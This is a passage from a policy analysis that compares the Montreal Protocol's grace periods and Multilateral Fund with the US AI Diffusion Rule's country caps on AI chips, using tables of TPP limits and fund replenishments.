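The damage from CFCs depends mainly on the world's total releases and much less on when they happen, so the harm from the delay can be estimated in tonnes. Suppose Article 5 parties had used 140,000 tonnes a year from 1996 until the freeze, taken that amount as their baseline, and then used exactly what the timetable allowed. They would have used about 1.5 million tonnes by the end of 2009. Non-Article 5 parties used 918,000 tonnes in 1986, so the fourteen extra years for most of the world's population added about as much as nineteen months of the other countries' consumption at the 1986 rate.

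Requiring every country to reach zero mattered as much as the low starting level. In 1997 about 4.4 billion people lived in Article 5 countries. At the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms each, they could have used 1.3 million tonnes a year, slightly more than the world's use of CFCs and halons in 1986. A permanent exemption could eventually have cancelled out all of the other countries' cuts. The fixed date for reaching zero limited the extra use and left companies little reason to build factories they would soon have to close.

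Extra time under a limit on AI computing power would add as little danger as it did under the ozone treaty only if the danger came, as with ozone, from everyone's combined use. If it came from a single very large training run, a country with a few thousand chips would add almost nothing to it, but a country that used its extra time to build a large enough data centre could create all of the danger alone. A grace period would then need to cap each country's total stock of chips well below the number such a run requires.

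## How the Diffusion Rule's country caps worked

The Diffusion Rule capped every Tier 2 country's stock of chips. Buyers had four main legal routes for getting chips, and only chips shipped under ordinary export licences counted against the cap. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, gives the limits in TPP. The table converts them into H100s (15,831 TPP each) and GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip (about 60,000 TPP each).

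| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | In GB300s | Counts against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,699 | 448 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 49,901 | 13,167 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company per country | 39,984 to 319,875 | 10,550 to 84,400 | No |
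| Universal validated end user | 25% of the company's total outside Tier 1, and 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | No |

### Small orders

The low-volume exception let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. The allowance reset each January, so a buyer could build up about 5,100 H100s over three years. The buyer had to sign a certificate, and exporters had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The Rule defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group's subsidiaries in different countries shared one allowance.

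This annual allowance was generous for a university or a hospital. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so buying a full year's allowance would have cost more than $42 million.

The Rule did not limit how many buyers in one country could use the exception. Thirty buyers, each importing the full amount, could have brought in more chips in one year than the country cap allowed over three years. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), calls the exception a loophole because smugglers who already buy in small quantities could continue and would only leave more paperwork behind. It also notes that the exception loosened the rules for many countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, where every purchase had previously needed a licence.

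Chips below the BIS performance threshold, including Nvidia's H20, did not count towards the cap, according to *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group. Buyers in Tier 2 could also freely import powerful gaming chips, as long as the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centres.

### Licences under the cap

A larger order needed a licence unless the buyer was a validated end user. BIS would presume in favour of each application until the licences it had granted for that country totalled 790 million TPP, and would then follow a "policy of denial". Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. The cap covered 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more, unless its government had given the US government the security assurances that could double the cap.

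CSIS describes access as first come, first served. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, warned that this would lead firms to apply early, ask for more than they needed and perhaps use up a cap just to block competitors. As a partial safeguard, the Rule required applicants to submit a purchase order. BIS would generally license no more than the order covered, and most of these licences would last only a year. But a purchase order could be conditional on the licence, so placing one carried little risk.

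The association also warned that a single large cloud company could fill a country's cap. This is plausible, since Patel and colleagues calculate that one cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, an investment of around $1 billion, would have been enough. But they expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to become universal validated end users, whose chips would not have counted toward the cap, so the danger came from cloud companies without that status.

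BIS's method of counting was cruder than the ozone treaty's, which subtracts a country's exports. The cap was described in the Rule as a limit on the chips installed in a country, but BIS planned to measure it by adding up licences, and the Rule's text included no deduction for chips that broke down or left the country. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that replacing a failed chip could use up part of the cap, and that countries that make or package chips for export would exceed their caps because goods passing through would be counted. A separate exception for private manufacturers would probably have kept much of this trade out of the count, although the association objected that the exception did not cover repairs.

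### Companies with their own limits

National validated end user status let a company based anywhere outside Tier 3 import chips into one named country, up to a limit of its own. That limit was twice the country cap by the end of 2025 and more than six times the cap in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that a company's chips would stop counting against the country's cap once it had this status. Chips that had failed or that the company had resold did not count toward the company's limit, but the country cap had no such deduction.

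The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, interprets the separate limit as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American AI standards. A country could benefit only if a company was willing to build there and could satisfy four US government departments about its security. CSIS expected firms from Tier 2 countries to find this harder than the big American cloud companies, which already had most of the required systems.

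Only companies from Tier 1 could become universal validated end users. BIS required them to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in a single country such as India. If the company doubled its total stock, these limits would double too. Once a company owned more than about 713,000 H100-equivalents, its 7% share was larger than the cap for an entire country, and several such companies could each have used their full share in the same country.

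The country cap therefore restricted who could own the chips in a country more than how many chips the country could host. CSIS expected owners of data centres in Tier 2 to lease them to American cloud companies, since the owners would have to repay their loans even if the buildings were half empty. The 7% limit would also have constrained some of those companies. Oracle, for example, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the limit.

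### What a fixed cap buys

Because BIS set the cap in TPP, it bought fewer chips of each new generation. CSIS's conversions imply about 36,000 TPP for Nvidia's B200, which came between the H100 and the GB300:

- H100: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 = about 49,900 chips
- B200: 790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 21,900 chips
- GB300: 790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = about 13,200 chips

CSIS estimated that the cap would allow only about 6,400 of the best chips of 2027. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the TPP of some members' products had almost quadrupled in two years, and that those members expected it to double or triple again in future products.

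The cap was shrinking more slowly than these numbers make it seem. On paper, 13,200 GB300s do the same amount of arithmetic as 49,900 H100s, so the country would not have lost any computing power, but it would have fallen behind everyone else. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis projection that American AI developers and cloud companies would have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States by the end of 2025. If each of those was only as powerful as an H100, a full country cap equalled about 0.35% of the American stock. CSIS also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, which makes it about three times as high after three years. Even if American companies had only replaced their old chips with new ones, without adding more, the cap would have fallen to about 0.12% of their stock.

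BIS could have made the country cap rise over time. It had written an eightfold increase into the limits for national validated end users, and the limits for universal ones were percentages, so the amounts they allowed rose with the companies' purchases. CSIS recommended revising the thresholds every year so that Tier 2 countries would not fear that Washington was deliberately leaving them behind.

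Leaving capped countries behind was close to the purpose of the cap, though. A rough calculation suggests that the cap was too high to keep a country from the frontier of January 2025, but that a fixed cap would have held it further back as the frontier advanced. According to CSIS, the Rule put the frontier at models whose training took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At its advertised speed for 16-bit numbers, an H100 does 989.4 trillion operations a second, so the full cap of 49,901 would do about 4.9 × 10¹⁹. Real training is slower. At 40% of the advertised speed, the chips would do about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and take about five million seconds, or 59 days, to complete 10²⁶. A country that put its entire cap into one data centre, and whose licences allowed such training, could therefore have reached the Rule's frontier in two months. A model that needed ten times as many operations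 would have taken about nineteen months.

The ozone limits did not have this problem, because a tonne of CFCs does about as much damage in one year as in another.

### India and Estonia

Unlike the ozone treaty's ceiling for Article 5 parties, the cap did not depend on population. India has about 1,450 million people and Estonia about 1.4 million. Estonia is not an Article 5 party, so its ozone figures are only what the ceiling would have allowed if it had applied.

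| | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip cap, in H100s | 49,901 | 49,901 |
| Chip cap per million people | 34 | 35,600 |
| Ozone ceiling, in tonnes a year | 435,000 | 420 |
| Ozone ceiling per million people | 300 | 300 |

Per person, Estonia's chip cap was about a thousand times India's. The Semiconductor Industry Association made the same complaint about India and Luxembourg.

A per-person cap would also have produced extreme results. Setting it at India's per-person allowance would have limited Estonia to 48 H100s, while setting it at Estonia's would have allowed India almost 52 million, more than three times the number of AI chips that SemiAnalysis projected for the whole United States. BIS had a reason to leave population out, because it was worried about large clusters, and training a given model takes the same number of chips in a small country as in a big one.

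Population matters much more for the ordinary uses of AI than for training advanced models. A country with a thousand times as many patients and schoolchildren needs far more computing power to serve them, even if it never trains an advanced model. An international agreement could treat training and ordinary use separately by limiting the size of any single cluster and capping each country's total computing power based on its population.

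The equal cap was in one respect more favorable to latecomers than the ozone treaty. The treaty based most Article 5 parties' limits on their past use, and a chip cap calculated that way would have given almost nothing to a country that had not yet bought any chips.

### Deadlines and later years

The Rule's delays were for companies, and the dates were the same for rich and poor destinations. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and validated end users had until 15 January 2026 to meet the strictest security standards. Shipments already on their way on 15 May could continue under the old rules if they were completed by 16 June. BIS said the delay would give companies time to learn the Rule and comment on it.

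BIS also planned to count exports from 1 January 2025, so that countries would not use the delay to stock up. But Patel and colleagues thought it unclear how the agency would learn about shipments made before reporting was required.

The caps ran only to the end of 2027. BIS declined to set quantities for later years, saying that security needs, world politics and the industry were all changing. Countries therefore could not know their caps for 2028, which was a serious problem for anyone planning a data centre, since these take years to build and usually depend on borrowed money. Article 5 parties faced a much stricter limit on CFCs, but from 1990 they knew it would reach zero in 2010.

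The Rule also lacked a procedure for moving up to Tier 1. Its preamble, as quoted by the Semiconductor Industry Association, described Tier 1 countries as places where the government had taken measures against diversion and firms would use advanced AI to advance interests shared with the United States. A Tier 2 government could try to meet this description, but the regulation did not specify what measures would be enough or how to apply. BIS could have added countries to Tier 1 by amending the list, but nothing a country did would have entitled it to be added. CSIS proposed an intermediate "Tier 2A", with higher caps for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

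The ozone treaty treated CFC users unequally only until Article 5 parties had to reach zero too. Under the Diffusion Rule, Tier 1 countries would have kept adding chips without limit while Tier 2 countries stayed capped, possibly permanently. Buyers who expected CFCs to disappear had a reason to switch to something else, but Tier 2 buyers who expected chips to become more valuable and couldn't get enough of them would have had a reason to look for another seller.

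Several critics expected this. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that customers would turn to other suppliers, even ones with worse and less secure products. CSIS thought that wealthier Tier 2 countries might jointly develop less powerful chips. It did not expect China to fill the gap quickly, because in early 2025 Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and China needed most of them at home.

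### Who would have reached the cap

The caps never took effect in practice, so every claim about their impact, from supporters or critics, is a forecast.

Supporters argued that the caps would constrain only a few countries. Most AI data centres were in Tier 1, and most orders elsewhere were small enough for the low-volume exception. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the Rule "streamlines licensing hurdles for both large and small chip orders". Patel and colleagues, who were otherwise critical, thought it might not reduce total shipments much, because companies could build in Tier 1 instead or leave the chips with American cloud companies.

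Data centre plans suggest which countries the caps would have constrained. According to CSIS, only four Tier 2 countries had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI capacity planned, compared with nine of the 18 Tier 1 allies. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a full country cap of H100s would need about 70 megawatts. Newer chips do more arithmetic for the same electricity, so a full cap of them would need less.

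CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Malaysia was due to have 3,500 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2027. Nearly half of that was designed for the most advanced chips, about 25 times the capacity that the chips allowed under the cap would have filled. India came second, with about 3,000 megawatts planned, but it had some protection because American cloud companies were behind more of its projects. In Brazil, one campus in São Paulo was due to grow beyond 350 megawatts, five times the cap. CSIS also named Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as affected countries. The Emirates' position was mixed, because the country already had an understanding with Washington and was well placed to get a company approved as a national validated end user.

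That makes seven of the roughly 150 countries in Tier 2. If CSIS was right, the supporters were right about the number of countries, but that number is a poor measure of how many people the caps would have affected, because India alone has more people than all Tier 1 countries combined.

Morrison Foerster records that US partners and allies protested against the Rule's impact before the Trump administration dropped the Rule. Companies were divided. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Rule flawed and complained that BIS had not formally consulted the industry. Anthropic, an American AI developer, strongly supported the Rule as a way to curb smuggling in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and wanted any changes to help ensure that new AI infrastructure would be built in the United States and by American firms. Both had a commercial interest,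 since the association's members sell chips abroad and Anthropic competes with foreign developers.

Four of the countries on CSIS's list, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, are under new restrictions. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to these countries and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

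For most developing countries, the old cap was probably far above what anyone planned to buy before 2028. These countries would have struggled to show a financial loss, even if they objected to the cap. A fund that paid only for demonstrated costs would have owed Kenya very little but might have owed Malaysia billions of dollars.

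## How the Multilateral Fund calculates and pays costs

The Multilateral Fund pays only for demonstrated costs. A country must show how much extra a particular factory, repair trade or government office will have to spend to give up a chemical. Being poor or having joined the ozone treaty does not by itself entitle a country to money. By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of volunteer experts who advise the treaty's parties.

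### What Articles 10 and 10A promise

The London Amendment of 1990 turned the 1987 treaty's vague promise of aid into an obligation. Rich countries accepted this largely because China and India might otherwise have stayed out. Under the new Article 10, in UNEP's published text, the treaty's financial mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties so that they can comply.

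An incremental cost is the extra amount a firm spends because of the treaty. If a factory was already about to replace a worn-out machine, only the extra price of one that works without CFCs is incremental. The word "agreed" limits the promise to costs that the Fund's governing bodies, not the applicant, decide are eligible under their rules. Donors must cover all eligible costs.

Contributions must also come on top of other aid, so a government is not supposed to pay its share by cutting a health programme. Nobody can really check this, because it depends on what the donor would have given without the Fund. Donors also protected themselves through the last paragraph of Article 10, which provides that the mechanism is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Paying into the Fund therefore did not commit them to paying for other environmental problems.

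Article 10A, on technology, requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available safe substitutes reach Article 5 parties quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". The duty falls on governments, but companies own most of the patents, and the article does not require governments to make companies license them. The Fund mostly handles this problem by paying royalties, which works if the owner is willing to sell at a price the Fund accepts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), on a preparatory meeting in Bangkok, records continuing complaints. India objected to intellectual property barriers to new propellants for medical inhalers, and Argentina was worried that Latin America had only one supplier of the chemicals that make foam expand.

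Under the London text, an Article 5 party that has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the Ozone Secretariat. The other parties must consider the case at their next meeting and may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then. The country's obligation remains, but donors who underpay the Fund may have to excuse countries that could not comply as a result.

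### Who pays and who decides

Non-Article 5 parties finance the Fund. Their shares are based on the scale that divides up the United Nations budget, which depends mainly on national income. The Fund's treasurer removes the Article 5 parties from that scale and recalculates the remaining shares. No country pays more than 22%, which is the United States' share. China, one of the largest contributors to the UN budget, owes the Fund nothing, so most donors pay a larger percentage of the Fund's budget than of the UN's. Article 10 encourages Article 5 parties to contribute but does not require them to.

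A donor can pay in cash or promissory notes, or cover part of its contribution by running approved projects itself. Since 2000 many donors have paid in their own currencies at an exchange rate that the parties fix in advance. This makes budgeting easier for finance ministries, but the Fund gets fewer dollars if those currencies then fall.

An Executive Committee of 14 members runs the Fund between the parties' annual meetings. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), a note prepared for the Kigali meeting, Article 5 parties choose seven members and the other parties choose seven. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each have two of the Article 5 seats, and the seventh rotates among the regions. The chair alternates every year between the two groups. Lesotho held it in 2026, with Australia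 as vice-chair, and a non-Article 5 party takes over for 2027.

The Committee tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, it votes under the same double-majority rule as the parties. When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of one group can block it. At the World Bank, by contrast, shareholders have votes roughly in proportion to their capital, so the countries that contribute most of the money hold most of the votes.

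The Committee approves projects and writes the detailed cost rules, but the parties as a whole set the Fund's budget, under the same double-majority rule. If all 51 non-Article 5 parties voted, at least 26 of them would have to support a larger budget, so the recipients cannot impose one. The parties have never held such a vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in July 2026, when a vote on a committee's membership seemed possible, the head of the Ozone Secretariat pointed out that it would be the first ever under the Protocol.

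Four international agencies carry out most of the projects: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and UNEP. They add a fee for this, which the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assumes averages 9.6% of a project's cost.

### A refrigerator factory applies

A hypothetical company in an Article 5 country in the late 1990s makes 100,000 refrigerators a year. It uses one CFC as the coolant and another to expand the insulating foam. Each refrigerator takes 0.8 kilograms of the two combined, so the company uses 80,000 kilograms a year. A firm from a rich country owns 20% of the company.

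The company has to apply through its government's ozone office rather than directly to the Fund. The Fund usually helps pay for that office's staff. The government then asks one of the agencies to prepare a project. Engineers visit the plant, check purchase records to find out how much CFC it uses, and price the new equipment. They also check when the company installed its production line, because the Fund does not pay to convert CFC lines installed after July 1995. Without that cutoff, a company could build a line in order to be paid for giving it up.

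Once the government has endorsed the plan, the agency sends it to the Fund's secretariat in Montreal, which is separate from the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi. The staff compare its prices with those of earlier projects and may object to individual machines. The Executive Committee then decides on the grant.

The money goes to the agency, which buys the equipment or repays the company as the work proceeds. Engineers install the new line, run trials and train the workers. The company has to destroy or disable its old CFC equipment so that it can't switch back or sell the machines. The agency then files a completion report and returns any money left over.

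### Working out the grant

The parties keep an "indicative list" of the kinds of cost the Fund may cover. For manufacturers, the list includes converting plants or building new ones, adapting technology to local conditions, training, patents, designs and royalties. It also includes the higher running costs of substitutes and the loss when a firm scraps equipment before the end of its useful life. For equipment users, it includes replacing equipment early, and recycling and destroying old chemicals.

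Suppose the refrigerator company chooses a flammable coolant, which needs gas alarms and better ventilation. All the amounts in the table are invented.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New machines, safety equipment, trials and training | $1,200,000 |
| Minus the value of extra capacity in the new machines | –$150,000 |
| Plus dearer materials, $3.00 per refrigerator for one year | +$300,000 |
| Minus savings on coolant, $0.50 per refrigerator for one year | –$50,000 |
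| Incremental cost | $1,300,000 |
| Minus the foreign owner's 20% | –$260,000 |
| Grant | $1,040,000 |
| Grant divided by 80,000 kilograms | $13.00 per kilogram |

The Fund subtracts the extra capacity because the treaty did not require the company to expand. It subtracts the foreign owner's share because its purpose is to help developing countries, and a firm from a rich country can pay for its own part of a factory.

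The last line determines whether the company gets the full amount. The Executive Committee sets a cost-effectiveness limit for each industry, in dollars per kilogram phased out, with the kilograms weighted by ozone-depleting potential. In 1995 it set the limit for household refrigerators at $13.76. Both CFCs in the example have a potential of 1, so the weighting doesn't change the project's figure, which is just under the limit.

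If the equipment had cost $300,000 more, the calculated grant would have been $1,280,000, or $16.00 per kilogram. The Fund would have paid at most $13.76 per kilogram, or $1,100,800 for 80,000 kilograms, and the company would have had to pay the remaining $179,200. The limits make applicants look for cheaper methods and direct money towards industries where a kilogram costs less to remove.

The period for running costs affects the result just as much. With four years instead of one, the calculation before the limit would be:

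($1,050,000 + 4 × $250,000) × 80% = $1,640,000

That is $600,000 more for the same factory. When the Committee approves the grant, nobody knows whether the company will pay more for materials for as long as it makes refrigerators or only until substitutes get cheaper. The number of years is therefore negotiated, although it looks like a technical detail.

### Paying countries in instalments

In its early years the Fund mostly paid for one factory at a time, which didn't stop a country from opening or expanding other factories while it converted some. The Fund now works mainly through multi-year agreements with governments. A government accepts a yearly maximum for the country's total use of controlled chemicals, and the Executive Committee agrees in principle to a total sum, which it pays in instalments.

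Before most instalments, independent checkers compare import licences, customs records and factory accounts with the agreed maximum. If the country has used more than that, the Committee can withhold or reduce the next instalment. CFC producers received money on similar terms. In 1999 the Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over about a decade to close its CFC plants gradually.

Each country also has a "starting point", the quantity of a chemical for which it can claim funding. Every approved project reduces that quantity, so the Fund does not pay twice to remove the same kilogram. A country that has an agreement to give up HCFCs completely has nothing left to claim for. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel says such a country can still ask to change its targets, for example to keep a small amount for servicing after 2030, but will not get more money for doing so. The Committee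 also wants agencies to hold back 10% of the money for refrigerator and air-conditioner repair until the last year of an HCFC plan, which gives the government a reason to finish.

The first HFC plans follow the same model. By October 2026 the Committee had approved them for 91 countries, for a total of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That averages $1.9 million per country, and many of the plans run for several years.

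Many of these countries have no factories to convert. Nearly all their HFCs go into repairing air conditioners and refrigerators, so the money pays for training technicians, customs officers and officials. Dollars per kilogram is a poor measure of this work because an island that imports 10 tonnes of refrigerant needs a licensing law, a database and a training course, just as a country that imports 1,000 tonnes does. The island's cost per kilogram can be many times higher. The Fund gives the smallest users separate terms, but Cuba argued in Bangkok that even the first-stage plans did not give them enough.

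### How much money the Fund has had

The parties set the Fund's budget every three years, in a decision called a replenishment. The budget includes new contributions and money left over from earlier periods. The figures up to 2026 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and those for 2027–29 come from the Ozone Secretariat.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
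|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | $437.5 million | $70 million | $507.5 million |
| 2018–20 | $500 million | $40 million | $540 million |
| 2021–23 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–26 | $525.6 million | $439.4 million | $965 million |
| 2027–29 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

The parties agreed on the latest sum in Kigali in November 2026. The total is 28% lower than for 2024–26, and new contributions are 32% lower. These new contributions are the smallest since the Fund's first period, 1991–93, when donors gave $240 million. In every period in between, they gave at least $400 million. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

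At its 22% ceiling, the United States owes about $79 million of the new money, or $26 million a year.

### Why the parties agreed on less than the estimate

The parties had asked the panel to estimate how much the Fund would need. In May 2026, the panel first estimated between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. After the Bangkok meeting, it lowered the range to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported during the Kigali talks. The $695 million the parties agreed on is 57% of the low end of the revised range and 41% of the high end.

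Donors had criticized the estimate in Bangkok. The United States complained that the panel was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union asked for estimates based on what countries actually use and what earlier projects actually cost. Australia and the United States also said that the last budget had far exceeded what Article 5 parties needed. The Bulletin does not report any donor disputing the duty to pay.

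Their best argument concerned baselines. The panel had measured each country's cuts from its treaty baseline, as it understood its instructions, and not from its current use. If a country has an HFC baseline of 1,000 tonnes and has to be 10% below it by 2029, the panel would count 100 tonnes of cuts. But if the country uses only 700 tonnes, it is already 200 tonnes below its limit of 900 and could increase its use. This is not rare, because HFC baselines are generous. Some of the money would still have been useful, though, because demand for cooling is growing fast in many of these countries and a factory that converts now will not need HFCs later.

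Two of the panel's other assumptions raised the total. It expected the 19 Article 5 parties that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment by April 2026 to do so by 2029, and conceded to Japan that this was optimistic. For the top of its range, it assumed that converting HCFC factories would cost as much as the Fund's guidelines allowed. Using average costs from past projects, which were evidently well below those limits, reduced its estimate for HCFC users from $549 million to $428 million.

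Much of the range reflected only the timing of payments. The panel estimated that HFC work in 2027–29 would cost $970 million to $1,053 million with early payment. With more gradual payment, the estimate fell to $702 million to $781 million, but the cost for 2030–32 then rose by more than $170 million.

Some of the panel's choices lowered the estimate. It left out the cost of offices to manage the projects and took 15% off the cost of all factory conversions because it assumed that foreigners owned that share of the factories. It calculated that reversing both choices could add around 15% to the total. It also left out digital tools for repair workshops and most of the cost of collecting and destroying old refrigerants, which several Article 5 parties wanted to include.

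The estimate was probably too high, but $695 million may still not be enough. Article 5 parties have to finish nearly all of their HCFC phase-out by 2030. In the panel's May figures, the lowest cost for this was $451 million, and running the Fund and the national ozone offices would take another $129 million. That would leave $115 million for HFCs, for which the lowest estimate was $702 million. Donors would reply that the HFC figure is four times what the Committee has so far approved for first-stage plans in 91 countries, but this comparison is a little unfair because the first stage requires the smallest cuts.

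### The unspent money

The donors also pointed to the large amounts carried over. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the carry-over into 2024–26 mainly to project delays caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. The parties had also decided earlier to keep $246 million from 2018–20 for use after 2023. But another $335 million was left over at the end of 2026, which New Zealand and the United States blamed on estimates that had been too high.

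The Fund carried over $335 million of its $965 million budget for 2024–26, so it committed about $630 million in those three years, assuming all the contributions came in. The new budget would then be about 10% more than the Fund committed, which makes the cut look much less severe, at least until 2029.

However, money can go unspent even when countries need it, because a small country may take years to pass a law, hire staff and agree on a plan with an agency. The carry-over also let donors announce a respectable total while contributing far less. They cannot do that again if the Fund spends the money this time. The panel expects the Fund to need $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–32, according to allAfrica. Without a carry-over, donors would have to nearly double their new contributions just to keep the total at $695 million.

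The Ozone Secretariat described the budget in the Kigali decision as "adequate". According to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), many delegates thought it did not fully reflect what countries would need.

Donor governments were also short of money, or at least reluctant to send it abroad. Gabbatiss (2026) calculated in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that pledges of public money to help developing countries with climate change fell by more than 70% in 2026. New contributions to the Fund fell by less than a third. One possible reason is that a formula sets each donor's share of the Fund, while governments choose how much to pledge for climate, but a single year's figures aren't enough to tell.

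### Who decides which costs count

Critics in developing countries have long objected that donors decide which costs count as "agreed". The promise to meet "all" costs therefore covers only those that donors are prepared to recognise. The Fund does not have to pay a cost that is not on the list, comes after the permitted period for running costs, or exceeds the limit per kilogram, even if the factory does incur it.

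At a meeting in Bangkok, Cuba proposed that the Executive Committee take account of the panel's findings on the smallest users when it revises its cost guidelines in 2028. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho supported the proposal. The European Union, Canada and the United States replied that the panel's report was not a proper basis for instructions to the Committee. Canada and the United States added that delegates were already discussing the matter in the budget talks. The meeting reached no consensus and dropped the proposal.

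The usual answer to the critics is that Article 5 parties have half the seats on the Committee and can block any rule they dislike. They also help choose the experts who estimate the costs. Some limit is necessary, because a fund that paid whatever companies asked for would soon be buying new factories for companies that needed only repairs. The gap between the limits and the cost of past HCFC projects suggests that the limits did not, on average, leave factories short of money.

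This answer is convincing for individual projects but less so for the rules and the budget. A veto is most useful to those who are content with the status quo. If the Committee cannot agree to recognise a new kind of cost, that cost remains unpaid and the donors lose nothing. Donors also lose nothing if there is no agreement on the budget, because then there is no new money. Recipients can threaten to miss their targets, and the London text gives them some cover for doing so, but many also want the ozone layer to recover and would rather take a smaller grant than carry out the threat.

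### Factories that have to convert twice

Substitutes sometimes become controlled chemicals too. In the 1990s many factories replaced the CFC in insulating foam with an HCFC, and the CFC in refrigerators with an HFC, often with the Fund's money and on the advice of its agencies. The parties later brought forward the HCFC deadline and then limited HFCs, which made the new equipment obsolete even for companies that had followed expert advice.

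Recipients argued that such companies should not have to pay because the advice had changed. Donors objected to paying for the same factory twice, and the Committee's 2010 rules for HCFCs partly met their objection. A second conversion qualified for full funding only if the country needed it to meet its targets up to 2020 or if it was among the cheapest ways to cut HCFCs. Otherwise the Fund paid only for installation, trials and training. The parties were more generous in Kigali in 2016, when they decided that companies that had already converted to HFCs could claim the cost of replacing them on the same terms as companies converting for the first time.

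The first conversion was clearly worthwhile for the ozone layer. The HCFC most common in foam does about a ninth as much ozone damage per kilogram as the CFC it replaced, and HFCs do none, so even temporary substitutes removed most of the harm years before better ones were affordable. The case for the first conversion is weaker for household refrigerators. A German company was already selling models with a hydrocarbon coolant in 1993, and factories that chose this technology never had to convert again. The Fund might have saved money by pushing more factories to use hydrocarbons, although these are flammable and many manufacturers and regulators were still wary of them.

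The risk of paying twice also affects companies that have not yet switched chemicals. Aircraft still depend on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. The panel's experts told delegates in Bangkok that the aviation industry would not commit much money to a leading substitute until it knew whether regulators would restrict that too, because it is one of the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS. The airlines are waiting because no fund will pay them if they choose the wrong substitute. A refrigerator factory in an Article 5 country has less reason to wait, because the Kigali rules let it claim funding for a second conversion.

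## What countries were asked to give in return for chips

The Multilateral Fund pays Article 5 parties for the extra work of complying with the ozone treaty. The Diffusion Rule offered a Tier 2 government more chips in return for extra work, but the government had to pay for that work and its companies had to buy the chips.

### Doubling the cap

A Tier 2 government could double its country's cap, from 790 million TPP to 1,580 million, by making an agreement with Washington. According to the White House's fact sheet of January 2025, the government would have had to bring its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies into line with American ones. In return, the country would have received permission to buy another 49,901 H100s. Its buyers would have paid the full cost, about $1.25 billion at CSIS's price.

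Matching American export controls is mostly administrative work. A government has to pass a law, hire licensing officers, train customs inspectors and check where chips go after they arrive. It may also lose business with China. The Multilateral Fund pays for very similar administrative work when an Article 5 party sets up import licences for refrigerants and trains customs officers to spot smuggled cylinders.

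The Diffusion Rule provided nothing for this. The US State Department's long-running Export Control and Related Border Security programme trains foreign licensing and customs officers, but the Rule did not entitle any government to its help.

Companies that wanted to become validated end users also had to meet the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and to report regularly on their chips. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, a universal validated end user also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building a data centre in a new one. BIS could then require a licence or add conditions.

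The companies paid for all of this themselves. Microsoft or Google could have spread the cost over data centres around the world, but a Kenyan company building its first would have had to recover all of it from that one site.

### The Gulf agreements

The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, the day President Trump began a tour of the Gulf. The administration replaced the Rule's published quantities with separate deals, starting with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both Article 5 parties.

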